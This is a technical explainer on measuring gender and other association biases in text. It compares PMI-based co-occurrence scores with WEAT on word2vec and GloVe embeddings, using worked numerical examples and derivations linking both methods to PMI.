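# Measuring association bias with PMI co-occurrence matrices and with word embeddings

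## Word co-occurrence, word embeddings and tests of association bias

Association bias in text is a difference in how closely a word is associated with one social group compared with another. In a collection of news articles, for example, "nurse" may appear near "she" and "woman" more often than near "he" and "man". Researchers measure such differences in two main ways. The first is to count how often the words appear near each other. The second is to train word embeddings on the articles. Embeddings represent each word as a list of a few hundred numbers, so researchers can compare the numbers for "nurse" with those for "she" and "he". Much of the best-known evidence of association bias comes from embeddings, and it is unclear how much of that bias was already in the text.

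"Bias" here means a difference in association. Machine learning also uses the word neutrally, for prior information of any kind. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), which introduced the standard bias test for embeddings, uses it this way too. It reserves "stereotyped" for biases that come from aspects of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and "prejudiced" for actions based on such biases. If flower names are closer to pleasant words than insect names are, that is a bias, though a harmless one. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), argues that a bias can be identified as harmful only by its consequences, so no algorithm could pick out harmful biases by itself. A bias score gives the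 direction and size of a difference in association, but judging whether that difference is a problem requires facts about society that the score does not contain.

### Counting words that appear together

A corpus is a body of text used as data, such as the whole of Wikipedia. To count co-occurrences, a program goes through the corpus one word at a time and records which words appear in the context window, a fixed number of words on either side. In the phrase "is traditionally followed by cherry pie, a traditional dessert", a window of four words around "cherry" covers the rest of the phrase, so "pie" and "dessert" each gain one co-occurrence with "cherry". The totals go into a co-occurrence matrix, a table with a row for each word and a column for each context word. The usual vocabulary is 10,000 to 50,000 words, according to *Embeddings*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language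 processing (2025). Most cells in a table that large are zero because most pairs of words never appear within the same window.

Here is a small part of such a table, with counts from Wikipedia. To keep the arithmetic short, the totals are computed as if these four rows and five columns were the whole corpus.

| | pie | sugar | data | computer | result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 25 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 486 |
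| strawberry | 60 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| digital | 5 | 4 | 1,683 | 1,670 | 85 | 3,447 |
| information | 5 | 13 | 3,982 | 3,325 | 378 | 7,703 |
| Total | 512 | 61 | 5,673 | 4,997 | 473 | 11,716 |

Raw counts are a poor measure of association because common words appear beside all sorts of words and reveal little about any of them. Jurafsky and Martin (2024) give "the", "it" and "they" as examples in an older version of the chapter *Vector Semantics and Embeddings*. The problem is acute when measuring gender bias. If "he" is three times as common as "she" in a corpus, a word with no lean towards either will co-occur with "he" three times as often, so raw counts would make almost every word look male.

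Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this. It compares how often two words co-occur with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

P(w, c) is the share of all co-occurrences that fall in the cell for w and c, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares that fall in the row for w and the column for c. A PMI of zero means that the words meet exactly as often as chance would have it. The textbook's appendix, *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, works through the table above with logarithms to base 2. "Information" and "data" have the largest count in it, 3,982, but both words are so frequent that chance alone would produce nearly as many, and their PMI is only 0.09. "Cherry" and "sugar" meet just 25 times. That is almost ten times the number expected by chance, and the PMI is 3.30. (Some researchers use natural logarithms instead, which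 changes the scale of the values but not their sign or order.)

PMI can also be negative. "Cherry" and "computer" score −6.7, because they meet far less often than chance would predict. Negative values are hard to trust, though. If two words each make up one in a million of the words in a corpus, chance predicts that they will meet about once in a million million pairs, and it takes an enormous corpus to establish that the true rate is lower still. A pair that never meets is worse, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The usual remedy is positive PMI, or PPMI, which replaces every negative value with zero:

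PPMI(w, c) = max(PMI(w, c), 0)

This also handles word pairs that never co-occur. PMI also favours rare words, and neither version corrects this. "Strawberry" co-occurs with "sugar" less often than "cherry" does (19 times against 25), yet its PMI with "sugar" is much higher, at 5.51, because "strawberry" is the rarer word. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) explain in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* that a rare word that appears with a target word even once often gets a high score, so a word's strongest associates tend to be obscure words.

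### Word vectors and cosine similarity

Each row of a co-occurrence matrix is a list of numbers that describes a word by the company it keeps. In mathematical terms the list is a vector, a direction in a space with one dimension per column, and two words that keep similar company have vectors that point in similar directions. The standard measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

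The dot product u · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Frequent words have longer vectors, so without dividing by the lengths |u| and |v| they would look similar to everything. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means no overlap and −1 means opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin use only the raw counts for "pie", "data" and "computer", and get a cosine of 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and one of 0.018 between "cherry" and "information".

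Word embeddings are vectors too, but much shorter ones, usually of 50 to 1,000 numbers, which a training procedure finds by repeated adjustment. The two best-known methods are word2vec and GloVe. The main variant of word2vec, skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), trains a simple classifier to tell the real neighbours of a word from words drawn at random. The numbers the classifier learns for each word become that word's embedding, and they have a close mathematical link to the PMI matrix. GloVe starts from the co-occurrence matrix and adjusts the vectors until the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant offset for each word, is close to the logarithm of their co-occurrence count. In both methods, the individual numbers in a vector have no clear meaning, unlike the cells of a count matrix, which record how often two words occur together.

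Cosine similarity and co-occurrence measure different things. "Wrote" and "book" often appear in the same sentence, which linguists call first-order co-occurrence. "Wrote" and "said" have similar neighbours even if they never appear together, because they are used in similar kinds of sentences. Linguists call this second-order co-occurrence. A direct bias score for "nurse" uses only the places where "nurse" itself appears near "she" or "he", while a score based on cosine similarity also reflects shared contexts. For example, if "nurse" and "she" both often appear near "mother", their vectors can become more similar even in a corpus where the two words never appear near each other.

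### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan took their design from a psychology test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. The IAT measures how quickly people sort words with two buttons. In one round, flower names and pleasant words share one button, while insect names and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, the pairings are reversed. Most people are faster with the first pairings, and psychologists take the gap in response times as a sign of how strongly the person associates flowers with pleasantness.

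The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) puts cosine similarity in the place of response time. It needs four lists of words. Two are target sets of equal size, X and Y, whose bias is in question, such as "math, algebra, geometry, calculus" and "poetry, literature, symphony, sculpture". The others are attribute sets, A and B, which stand for the poles of the comparison, such as "male, man, boy, brother, he" and "female, woman, girl, sister, she". Every target word w gets a score, its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B:

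s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that w lies closer to A. The effect size then compares the two target sets:

effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y

In an invented example, "algebra" and "geometry" score 0.10 and 0.06, and "poetry" and "sculpture" score −0.02 and −0.06. The averages are 0.08 and −0.04, a difference of 0.12. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.063, so the effect size is about 1.9. This is close to the maximum of 2.0, which requires all the words in X to have one score and all the words in Y another. If every score were a tenth as large, the effect size would still be about 1.9. The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, so it can be high even when the differences in cosine are small.

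The p-value comes from a permutation test. The null hypothesis is that the two target sets do not differ in their relative similarity to A and B. If that is true, it should not matter which target words are labelled X and which Y. The test pools the target words and splits them in half in every possible way. For each split, it subtracts the sum of the scores in one half from the sum in the other. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger result than the original split. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 splits.

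### The results of 2017

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on vectors that GloVe's inventors had already trained and released, so that the results would apply to embeddings in real use. The vectors have 300 numbers per word and were trained on a web crawl of 840 billion words, with a window of ten words. The word lists came from the original psychological studies, apart from some names that were too rare in the corpus. Every association they tested appeared in the embeddings in the same direction as in people.

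| Target words | Attribute words | IAT effect size | WEAT effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European-American names, African-American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
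| Science, arts | Male, female | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental disease, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The p-values ranged from about 10⁻⁸ to 0.018. The team also tested names from a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan. They had sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name and found that European-American names received 50% more interview invitations. In the embeddings, these European-American names were again closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant and unpleasant words.

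The magnitudes of the IAT and WEAT effect sizes in the table can't be compared, because IAT effect sizes are calculated from the response times of human participants, while WEAT has only words as its subjects. The values of 1.81 for the embeddings and 0.72 for people therefore don't show that the embeddings link gender and career more strongly than people do. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues liken the embedding to an average over everyone who wrote the corpus, with no way to see how those people differ from one another. The main finding is that the two tests agree in direction in all eight rows.

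Association tests on embeddings date from this paper, which circulated as a draft in August 2016 and appeared in *Science* in April 2017. The paper acknowledges that corpus linguists had long known the underlying idea, that text carries cultural stereotypes.

### Three possible sources of a measured bias

The title of the 2017 paper attributes the biases to language corpora, but Caliskan and colleagues measured them in trained vectors. Because the vectors are trained only on text, this attribution is plausible, but it still needs an argument. Two remarks in the paper give reason for caution: embeddings "substantially amplify" the signal in simple co-occurrence probabilities, and pilot studies with raw probabilities, on free rather than implicit associations, had given much weaker results. Those results may have been weaker because of the text itself, or because raw probabilities have the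 common-word problem that PMI was designed to remove. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) wrote that the existence of these biases was established but their origins were still "poorly understood".

A measured bias could come from the text. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than expected from its frequency, any reasonable measure of association should detect that.

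It could also come from training. An embedding compresses tens of thousands of columns into a few hundred numbers per word, which may strengthen some associations and blur others. Training also starts from random values, and word2vec draws its comparison words at random. Jurafsky and Martin warn that two runs on the same corpus can therefore produce different vectors.

The bias could instead come from the measuring formula, which includes the choice of attribute words, the use of cosines and, in WEAT, the division by a standard deviation. Valentini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts*, caution that differences in the frequency of the attribute words can affect embedding scores. Such a score could show a lean towards men or women that has little to do with how people wrote about them.

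A count matrix from the same corpus helps to separate these, because building it involves no learning. The same text, window and PMI formula always give the same numbers. Training therefore cannot have created a bias that appears in a direct score from the matrix. If an embedding shows a bias that the direct score lacks, the cause may be either training or the formula, since a cosine between trained vectors differs from a PMI value in both. The rows of the PPMI matrix are also vectors, so WEAT can be run on them to separate the two causes. Comparing that result with WEAT on the embedding changes the training but keeps the formula fixed, while comparing it with the direct score changes only the formula, because neither involves training.

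Comparing a count matrix with an embedding is fair only if their settings match. Word2vec and GloVe both give nearer words more weight. In a window of five, word2vec in effect counts an adjacent word in full and the fifth word as one fifth, and GloVe counts a word three places away as one third. A plain count matrix weights every word in the window equally. When Levy and colleagues gave count matrices and embeddings similar settings, most of the reported advantage of embeddings on tests of word similarity and analogy disappeared. Different settings could also explain a gap between two bias scores, so anyone who compares an embedding with a matrix that uses a different window or weighting risks wrongly attributing the gap to training.

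## Computing a bias score from a co-occurrence matrix

A program that builds a co-occurrence matrix splits the text into words, counts pairs of words and converts the counts to PMI. It needs several settings, and most of them change the bias scores. Many of the numbers in this section come from English Wikipedia, which *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* uses to measure how strongly single words are associated with women or men.

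### From text to counts

For the Wikipedia scores, the researchers put the text in lower case, removed punctuation, split the text into sentences and counted only pairs within a sentence. This affects the gender bias scores because pronouns often refer to someone in the previous sentence. In "Anna is a nurse. She works in Leeds", "nurse" and "she" are adjacent but don't count as a pair because they are in different sentences. The researchers also counted "nurse" and "nurses" as separate words, so each has a smaller count than the two would have combined.

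The next setting is the context window, here ten words on either side. The corpus has 1.2 billion words in 53.9 million sentences, or about 22 words per sentence, so the window covers much of a typical sentence. The same paper also uses film and television subtitles, which have only about five words per line. The window nearly always covers the whole subtitle line, so a larger one would change little.

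A small window mostly captures words from the same phrase. In "she worked as a nurse", "she" and "nurse" are four places apart, so a window of two misses the pair, though it would capture "his nurse". A large window gives higher counts and therefore less noise, but it includes more accidental pairs. Among common words, these pull PMI towards zero. Among rare words, they can inflate it, because one chance co-occurrence is enough for a high PMI. Levy and colleagues got their best PPMI results with a window of two on seven of eight word similarity and analogy tests, and they suspect this is part of the reason.

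Many programs then weight each pair by the distance between its words. Without weighting, "she worked as a nurse" adds one count for "she" and "nurse". It adds two fifths of a count under word2vec's scheme with a window of five, and a quarter under GloVe's. "His nurse" adds a full count in every case. Weighting therefore gives more influence to possessives, which often don't indicate the gender of the person described. The direct score for "assistant" in Wikipedia is −0.19, a slight male lean. Valentini (2025) suggests phrases such as "his assistant" as a cause in *Estimación de sesgos en textos con Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*. Valentini counted with GloVe's own program, which weights by distance unless the user turns this off.

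Some programs also delete words before counting co-occurrences. The Wikipedia study drops words that occur fewer than 100 times, which leaves a vocabulary of 172,748. Deletion moves the remaining words closer together, so two words that were eleven places apart can end up inside a window of ten. Levy and colleagues found in early experiments that this made little difference.

Word2vec also subsamples frequent words, deleting each occurrence at random with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the corpus and t is a threshold. Levy and colleagues set t to 0.00001. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) reports 11.8 million occurrences of "he" and 3.5 million of "she" in a 2021 copy of Wikipedia with about 1.7 billion words. Subsampling at that threshold would delete about 96% of the occurrences of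 "he" and 93% of those of "she". PMI should stay roughly the same, since pair counts and word totals shrink together, but it would be calculated from far less data.

### The direct score

The direct score is the PMI of a target word x with one set of attribute words, A, minus its PMI with the other set, B. Here A holds the female words and B the male ones, so a positive score means a lean towards women. PMI works for a set as it does for a single word. P(x, A) is the share of all co-occurrences that pair x with any word in A, and it equals P(x | A) × P(A). The PMI therefore simplifies:

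PMI(x, A) = log [ P(x, A) / (P(x) × P(A)) ] = log [ P(x | A) / P(x) ]

P(x | A) is the probability that a word found near one of the female words is x. Subtracting the same expression for B removes P(x):

PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

The target word's own frequency cancels. A rare word can still get a noisier score than a common one, because its counts are smaller, but rarity alone does not push the score in either direction. Writing n for counts, the score needs only four numbers:

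score = log [ (n(x, A) / n(A)) / (n(x, B) / n(B)) ]

n(x, A) is the number of co-occurrences between x and the female words, and n(A) is the number of all co-occurrences that involve a female word.

The formula is older than the research on bias in embeddings. Valentini traces it to Peter Turney, who used it in 2002 to separate favourable product reviews from unfavourable ones. Turney subtracted a two-word phrase's PMI with "poor" from its PMI with "excellent", using the number of search-engine results as counts. Bordia and Bowman applied an equivalent score to gender in 2019.

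Suppose a corpus yields 2,000 word pairs containing "she" and 6,000 containing "he". A target word appears in 12 of the pairs with "she" and 18 of the pairs with "he". It occurs more often with "he", but it accounts for 0.6% of the pairs with "she" and only 0.3% of the pairs with "he". The ratio of these percentages is 2, so the score is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 towards female.

Calculating the two PMI values separately gives the same answer. The number of pairs expected by chance is 300 × 2,000 / 100,000 = 6 with "she" and, by the same formula, 18 with "he". The PMI is ln(12/6) = 0.69 with "she" and ln(18/18) = 0 with "he".

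In the Wikipedia corpus, "nurse" scores 1.3172. Since e^1.3172 is about 3.7, a word near the female attribute words is 3.7 times as likely to be "nurse" as a word near the male ones. The score adjusts for how common each set of attribute words is, so 3.7 is not the ratio of raw co-occurrence counts. The study uses eight attribute words for each gender, and in the 2021 counts the male ones are about three times as common in total. At that ratio, a score of 1.3172 means that "nurse" appears near female words only about five times for every four times it appears near male words.

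The eight female words are "female", "woman", "girl", "sister", "she", "her", "hers" and "daughter". Because the formula adds up their counts, the most common words affect the score most. "She" and "her" make up 86% of all occurrences of the eight, and "he" and "his" make up the same share on the male side. The score for "nurse" therefore mostly reflects how often it occurs near female pronouns compared with male ones.

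*Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (Rekabsaz, West and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by computing a separate value for each attribute word and averaging them. With PMI, the target word's frequency still cancels. The average depends less on pronouns but is more exposed to chance, because "hers" would carry the same weight as "she" even though it occurs only 5,706 times in the 2021 corpus. One co-occurrence with "hers" would produce the same PMI as about 600 with "she". Two direct scores for the same word in the same corpus can therefore differ just because one study sums the counts and the other averages the PMI values.

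### Clipping, shifting and smoothing

*Why So Down?* (2019), a paper on negative PMI values, says PPMI works well in practice but seems unprincipled, because it is unclear what is lost by clipping those values to zero. Some of the loss is easy to see, at least for a direct score.

A second target word also appears in 300 pairs, 3 of them with "she" and 18 with "he". The counts expected by chance are again 6 and 18. The PMI is ln(3/6) = −0.69 with "she" and 0 with "he", which gives a score of −0.69, a clear male lean. PPMI keeps only associations stronger than chance, so it changes the −0.69 to 0 and the score becomes 0, even though the word appears near "she" half as often as expected by chance.

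Clipping also makes the score depend on the target word's own frequency again. The last two rows of this table have the same counts with "she" and "he" as the second word, and only the total number of pairs differs.

| Target word | Pairs in total | With "she" | With "he" | PMI score | PPMI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 300 | 12 | 18 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Second word | 300 | 3 | 18 | −0.69 | 0 |
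| Second word, if rarer | 200 | 3 | 18 | −0.69 | −0.41 |
| Second word, if rarer still | 100 | 3 | 18 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Rarer words are expected to have fewer co-occurrences by chance, so the same counts give them higher PMI values and clipping removes less. Two words with identical counts near "she" and "he" can therefore get different PPMI scores if one is more common in the rest of the corpus. For a direct score, unclipped PMI is safer wherever the counts allow it.

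Shifted PPMI subtracts a constant before it clips:

SPPMI(w, c) = max(PMI(w, c) − log k, 0)

The k comes from SGNS, where it is the number of random words the program draws for each real neighbour. Levy and colleagues tried values of 1, 5 and 15. Without clipping, the shift would not affect a direct score, because log k would cancel in the subtraction, as P(x) does. With clipping, the shift raises the threshold, so at k = 5 a pair must co-occur more than five times as often as chance predicts to get a value above zero. The first target word appears with "she" only twice as often as chance predicts, so its score falls from 0.69 to 0.

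Smoothing deals with PMI's preference for rare words. The version that Levy and colleagues took from word2vec raises the count of every context word to the power 0.75 before turning it into a probability:

P₀.₇₅(c) = count(c)^0.75 / (sum of count(c′)^0.75 over all context words c′)

Context distribution smoothing makes rare context words look more probable than they are, which lowers their PMI. Levy and colleagues recommend always using it, based on tests of word similarity and analogy.

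Smoothing shifts direct scores towards male, because "she" is rarer than "he" and smoothing lowers its PMI by more. In the worked example, every target word's score moves by 0.25 × ln 3 = 0.27, and the first word's score drops from 0.69 to 0.42. With the Wikipedia counts for "he" and "she", the shift would be about 0.3. Smoothing thus restores part of the common-word problem that PMI was meant to remove. Because every score shifts by the same amount, the order of the words stays the same, and so would a correlation between unclipped scores and, say, job statistics. But a score of zero no longer means that a word has no lean. Rekabsaz and colleagues smooth their PMI matrices, so the signs of their direct scores need to be interpreted with some care.

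### Pairs that never occur together

If a target word never appears near any of the female words, its PMI with them is minus infinity and the direct score is undefined. A common solution is to add a small constant to every count. The constant was 0.5 in the Wikipedia study with the "nurse" score, and 0.01 in both Valentini's thesis and the study of word frequency by Valentini and colleagues.

The choice of constant matters a great deal for rare words. Suppose a third target word occurs 18 times with "he" and never with "she", with the totals for "she" and "he" still at 2,000 and 6,000. Adding 0.5 to both pair counts gives a score of ln [ (0.5/2,000) / (18.5/6,000) ] = −2.5, while adding 0.01 gives −6.4. The text is the same in both cases, so the size of such a score depends more on the constant than on the corpus. The constant has less effect when there is more data. Adding 0.5 to the first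 target word's counts of 12 and 18 only moves its score from 0.69 to 0.71. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* gives 0.1 to 3 as the usual range, and notes that larger constants shrink all the non-zero values more.

Another option is to set PMI to zero for pairs that never occur and keep the other negative values. This works badly in a direct score because it can make a word that never occurs with "she" look more female than one that does. In the example, a word that never occurs with "she" would get a PMI of 0 with it, while a word that co-occurs with "she" three times gets −0.69.

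*Why So Down?* also mentions normalised PMI, which Gerlof Bouma introduced in 2009. This measure divides PMI by −log P(w, c), so a pair that never occurs gets −1. However, the divisor depends on how often the pair occurs, so the target word's frequency no longer cancels in the difference between the two values.

Pooling related words often helps more than these fixes, none of which adds information. Valentini gives the example of "nurture", which occurs about 3,000 times in the Wikipedia corpus and has a direct score of 0.33. Its rarer synonym "nourish" occurs about 700 times and scores −0.10, which is not significantly different from zero. A researcher who looked only at "nourish" could not tell whether the text has no bias or there is too little data to find one. Valentini recommends including synonyms and other forms of the target word when using a direct score.

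### Cosines between the rows

A direct score for "nurse" uses only the few cells where the row for "nurse" crosses the columns for the attribute words. WEAT on a PPMI matrix is a similarity score because it compares whole rows by their cosines.

Here is a matrix with three context words and PPMI values of 0 or 1:

| | birth | work | army |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| he | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| midwife | 1 | 1 | 0 |

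The row for "midwife" is identical to the row for "she", so their cosine is 1. "Midwife" and "he" share only the context "work", so their cosine is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. The similarity score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 towards female, all of it due to the context "birth", which "midwife" shares with "she". In this corpus "midwife" never occurs with "she" or "he", so its direct score is 0 with PPMI and undefined with PMI.

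Rekabsaz and colleagues describe the same effect for "nurse". "Nurse" shares contexts such as "woman" and "girl" with "she", but also "midwife" and "matron". They point out that the dictionary meaning of "midwife" is gender-neutral, and argue that such contexts add something other than gender to the score. They also accept that researchers sometimes want to include shared contexts. In a study of whether texts link girls with the colour pink, for example, part of the link may come from words for clothes that appear with both.

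Direct co-occurrence has almost no effect on these cosines. To compare "nurse" with "she", the formula multiplies the two words' rows column by column and adds the products. The co-occurrence of "nurse" with "she" enters only through the columns for those two words, and it contributes nothing there unless "she" appears near another "she", or "nurse" near another "nurse", more often than chance predicts. The other 172,746 columns, from a vocabulary of 172,748, measure shared contexts. A direct score and a similarity score from the same matrix therefore use almost entirely different evidence.

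Smoothing shifts all unclipped direct scores by the same amount, but in a cosine it reduces the weight of rare context words throughout the row. Levy and colleagues report that it improves results by more than three points per task on average. Clipping does less obvious harm in a cosine than in a direct score. With unclipped PMI, two words would become more similar because both occur near "army" less often than chance predicts, and PPMI removes this effect.

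"PPMI baseline" can refer to either a direct score or a similarity score. Brunet and colleagues use the term for WEAT on the rows of a PPMI matrix, which is a similarity score. Rekabsaz and colleagues list PPMI twice in one table of results, once with direct scores and once with cosines, and the two sets of numbers differ. Whether an embedding is more biased than "the PPMI baseline" could therefore depend on which score is meant.

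### Memory and computing time

Counting co-occurrences takes less time than training an embedding. On a desktop computer with four processor cores, counting took about 20 minutes for the Wikipedia study. SGNS took about an hour for each pass over a corpus. GloVe, which starts from the same kind of counts, took another five minutes for each of its 100 iterations, or more than eight hours in all. Counts are also easy to update. To see the effect of removing a document from the corpus, a program can subtract that document's counts, while an embedding would have to be retrained.

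The main drawback of count matrices is how much memory they need. A full table for 172,748 words has nearly 30 billion cells and takes up about 119 GB at four bytes per cell, against 0.2 GB for an embedding with 300 numbers per word. Leaving out the zeros saves memory, but not always enough. Levy and colleagues also tried a corpus of 10.5 billion words with a vocabulary of about 620,000. The count matrices needed too much memory to be practical, while SGNS finished each run in about half a day.

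However, their tests needed vectors for the whole vocabulary, while a researcher who wants only bias scores needs just part of the matrix. A direct score with sixteen attribute words uses sixteen columns, or about 2.8 million cells for the Wikipedia vocabulary. WEAT with eight words in each of its four lists uses 32 rows and the column totals.

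## Why word2vec and GloVe reproduce the associations in the counts

Word2vec's skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS) learns to tell real word pairs from random ones, and GloVe fits the logarithms of co-occurrence counts. Neither computes PMI, but the best fit for either method is the PMI matrix, up to a constant. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) proves this for SGNS. If training reached that fit, an embedding would hold the same associations as the counts, with the same strength. In practice training falls short of it, and bias scores also use the vectors in a way the proof does not cover.

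### From the SGNS objective to PMI

SGNS learns two vectors for each word. The word vector applies when the word is in the middle of the context window, and the context vector applies when it is one of the neighbours. Let x be the dot product of the word vector of w and the context vector of c. The classifier turns x into a probability that the pair is real:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

For each real pair, the program draws k random context words and pairs them with w as noise. Suppose for now that it draws words in proportion to their frequency. Over the whole corpus, w and c then form n(w, c) real pairs and, on average, k × n(w) × n(c) / N noise pairs, where N is the total number of real pairs. Training maximises the log-probability of the correct answers, which for this one pair of words is

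ℓ(x) = n(w, c) × log σ(x) + [k × n(w) × n(c) / N] × log σ(−x)

The first term grows with x and the second shrinks. At the maximum the derivative is zero:

n(w, c) × σ(−x) − [k × n(w) × n(c) / N] × σ(x) = 0

Because σ(x) / σ(−x) = e^x, this rearranges to

e^x = n(w, c) × N / (k × n(w) × n(c))

Taking logarithms gives Levy and Goldberg's result:

word vector · context vector = PMI(w, c) − log k

The first target word from the earlier examples appears in 300 of 100,000 pairs, including 12 with "she" and 18 with "he". By chance, we would expect 6 with "she" and 18 with "he". With k = 5, the program adds about 30 noise pairs with "she" and 90 with "he".

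| Context word | Real pairs | Noise pairs | Share that are real | PMI | Best dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 12 | 30 | 0.29 | 0.69 | −0.92 |
| he | 18 | 90 | 0.17 | 0 | −1.61 |

Each dot product is the logarithm of real pairs over noise pairs, for example ln(12/30) = −0.92. Landgraf and Bellay (2017), in *word2vec Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling is a Weighted Logistic PCA*, derive the same formula from the share of pairs that are real, by treating SGNS as a compressed form of logistic regression. Both dot products are negative only because noise pairs outnumber real pairs. Their difference is −0.92 − (−1.61) = 0.69, the same as the direct score from the counts. The log k term appears in both dot products and cancels when they are subtracted. With k = 15, they would be −2.01 and −2.71, and the difference would still be 0.69.

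Levy and Goldberg proposed shifted PPMI as a count-based substitute for SGNS. But SGNS has no clipping step, so unclipped PMI matches it better for comparing direct scores.

### From the GloVe loss to PMI

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) based GloVe on ratios of probabilities. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while the ratio for "gas" is 0.085. The ratio is 1.36 for "water", which relates to both, and 0.96 for "fashion", which relates to neither. They designed GloVe so that differences between word vectors would encode the logarithms of such ratios. They were not studying social bias, but with "she" and "he" in place of "ice" and "steam", the logarithm of the ratio for "nurse" is the direct score for "nurse".

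The method minimises a weighted sum of squared errors over all pairs of words:

J = sum of f(n(w, c)) × (w · c + b_w + b_c − log n(w, c))²

Here w and c stand for the word vector and the context vector, b_w and b_c are the offset terms, and f is a weight that depends on the count. The error for a pair is zero when

w · c = log n(w, c) − b_w − b_c

In a comparison between "she" and "he", the target word's own offset cancels:

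w · she − w · he = log [ n(w, she) / n(w, he) ] − (b_she − b_he)

For the first target word, the logarithm of the ratio of the raw counts is ln(12/18) = −0.41, which leans male. This is the common-word problem again, and only the offsets can correct it. If each offset equals the logarithm of the word's total count, then b_she − b_he = ln(2,000/6,000) = −1.10, and the difference becomes −0.41 + 1.10 = 0.69.

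Nothing in the loss forces the offsets to take those values. Levy and colleagues point out that GloVe learns them along with the vectors, which gives it a freedom that SGNS lacks. Newell, Kenyon-Dean and Cheung (2019), in *Deconstructing and reconstructing word embedding algorithms*, therefore looked at the offsets of a trained model. They found them very close to log(n(w) / √N). Any logarithm of a count splits exactly into

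log n(w, c) = log(n(w) / √N) + log(n(c) / √N) + PMI(w, c)

so offsets of that size leave the dot product to fit PMI with no shift at all. Qi, Bagheri and colleagues (2024), in *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings*, set the offsets to log n(w) instead, which leaves PMI − log N. In the example the cells would then be −10.8 and −11.5 rather than 0.69 and 0, but the difference is 0.69 either way. What would change a bias score is an offset for "she" or "he" that strays from the pattern. It would move the scores of all target words by the same amount.

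Newell and colleagues also tested how much these embeddings depend on PMI by building a new method from two features that SGNS and GloVe share: dot products that approximate PMI, and a loss that keeps very frequent pairs from dominating. The new method matched or beat both on 17 data sets. This is good evidence that these embeddings work because of PMI, although none of the 17 results is a bias score.

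### The noise exponent

In practice, word2vec draws noise words in proportion to n(c)^0.75, not to their plain frequency. Levy and Goldberg mention this in a footnote but use plain frequencies in their experiments. With this exponent, the dot product that maximises the objective is the smoothed PMI from the previous section, minus log k. An SGNS embedding therefore also has the shift towards male that smoothing causes in a count matrix.

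In the worked example, this lowers every score by 0.27:

| Target word | Plain frequencies | Exponent 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First word (12 with "she", 18 with "he") | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| A word with no lean | 0 | −0.27 |
| Second word (3 with "she", 18 with "he") | −0.69 | −0.97 |

In WEAT, the shift cancels between the two target sets. The gap between the first and second words is 1.39 in both columns, and their standard deviation is also the same. The scores of single words keep the shift, so a claim such as "most occupations lean male in this embedding" could be partly due to the exponent.

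These figures are calculated assuming exact factorisation, where every dot product reaches its best value. The shift in an actual embedding could be larger or smaller. GloVe has no noise words, so it has no such shift. The number 0.75 also appears in its weight f, but there it affects how closely GloVe fits each count, not the value it fits.

### Too few dimensions

The proof for SGNS assumes that each dot product can take its best value independently of the others, which requires very long vectors. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary has 189,533 words, so the PMI matrix has about 36 billion cells. An embedding with two 300-number vectors per word has 114 million numbers, or one for every 316 cells.

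Levy and Goldberg measured how far SGNS training fell short of the best possible value of its objective. With k = 5, the gap was 39% at 100 dimensions, 36% at 500 and 7% at 1,000. With k = 15, it was between 6% and 8% at all three sizes. These are totals over a sample of ten million word pairs, so they don't give the error in the few cells that a gender score depends on.

The problem would remain even if text were simple. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) analyses an idealised corpus in which every document is a mixture of K topics. In that corpus, the ratio P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)), minus 1, can be represented exactly in K − 1 dimensions. But SGNS and GloVe fit the logarithm of the ratio, which generally needs as many dimensions as there are words.

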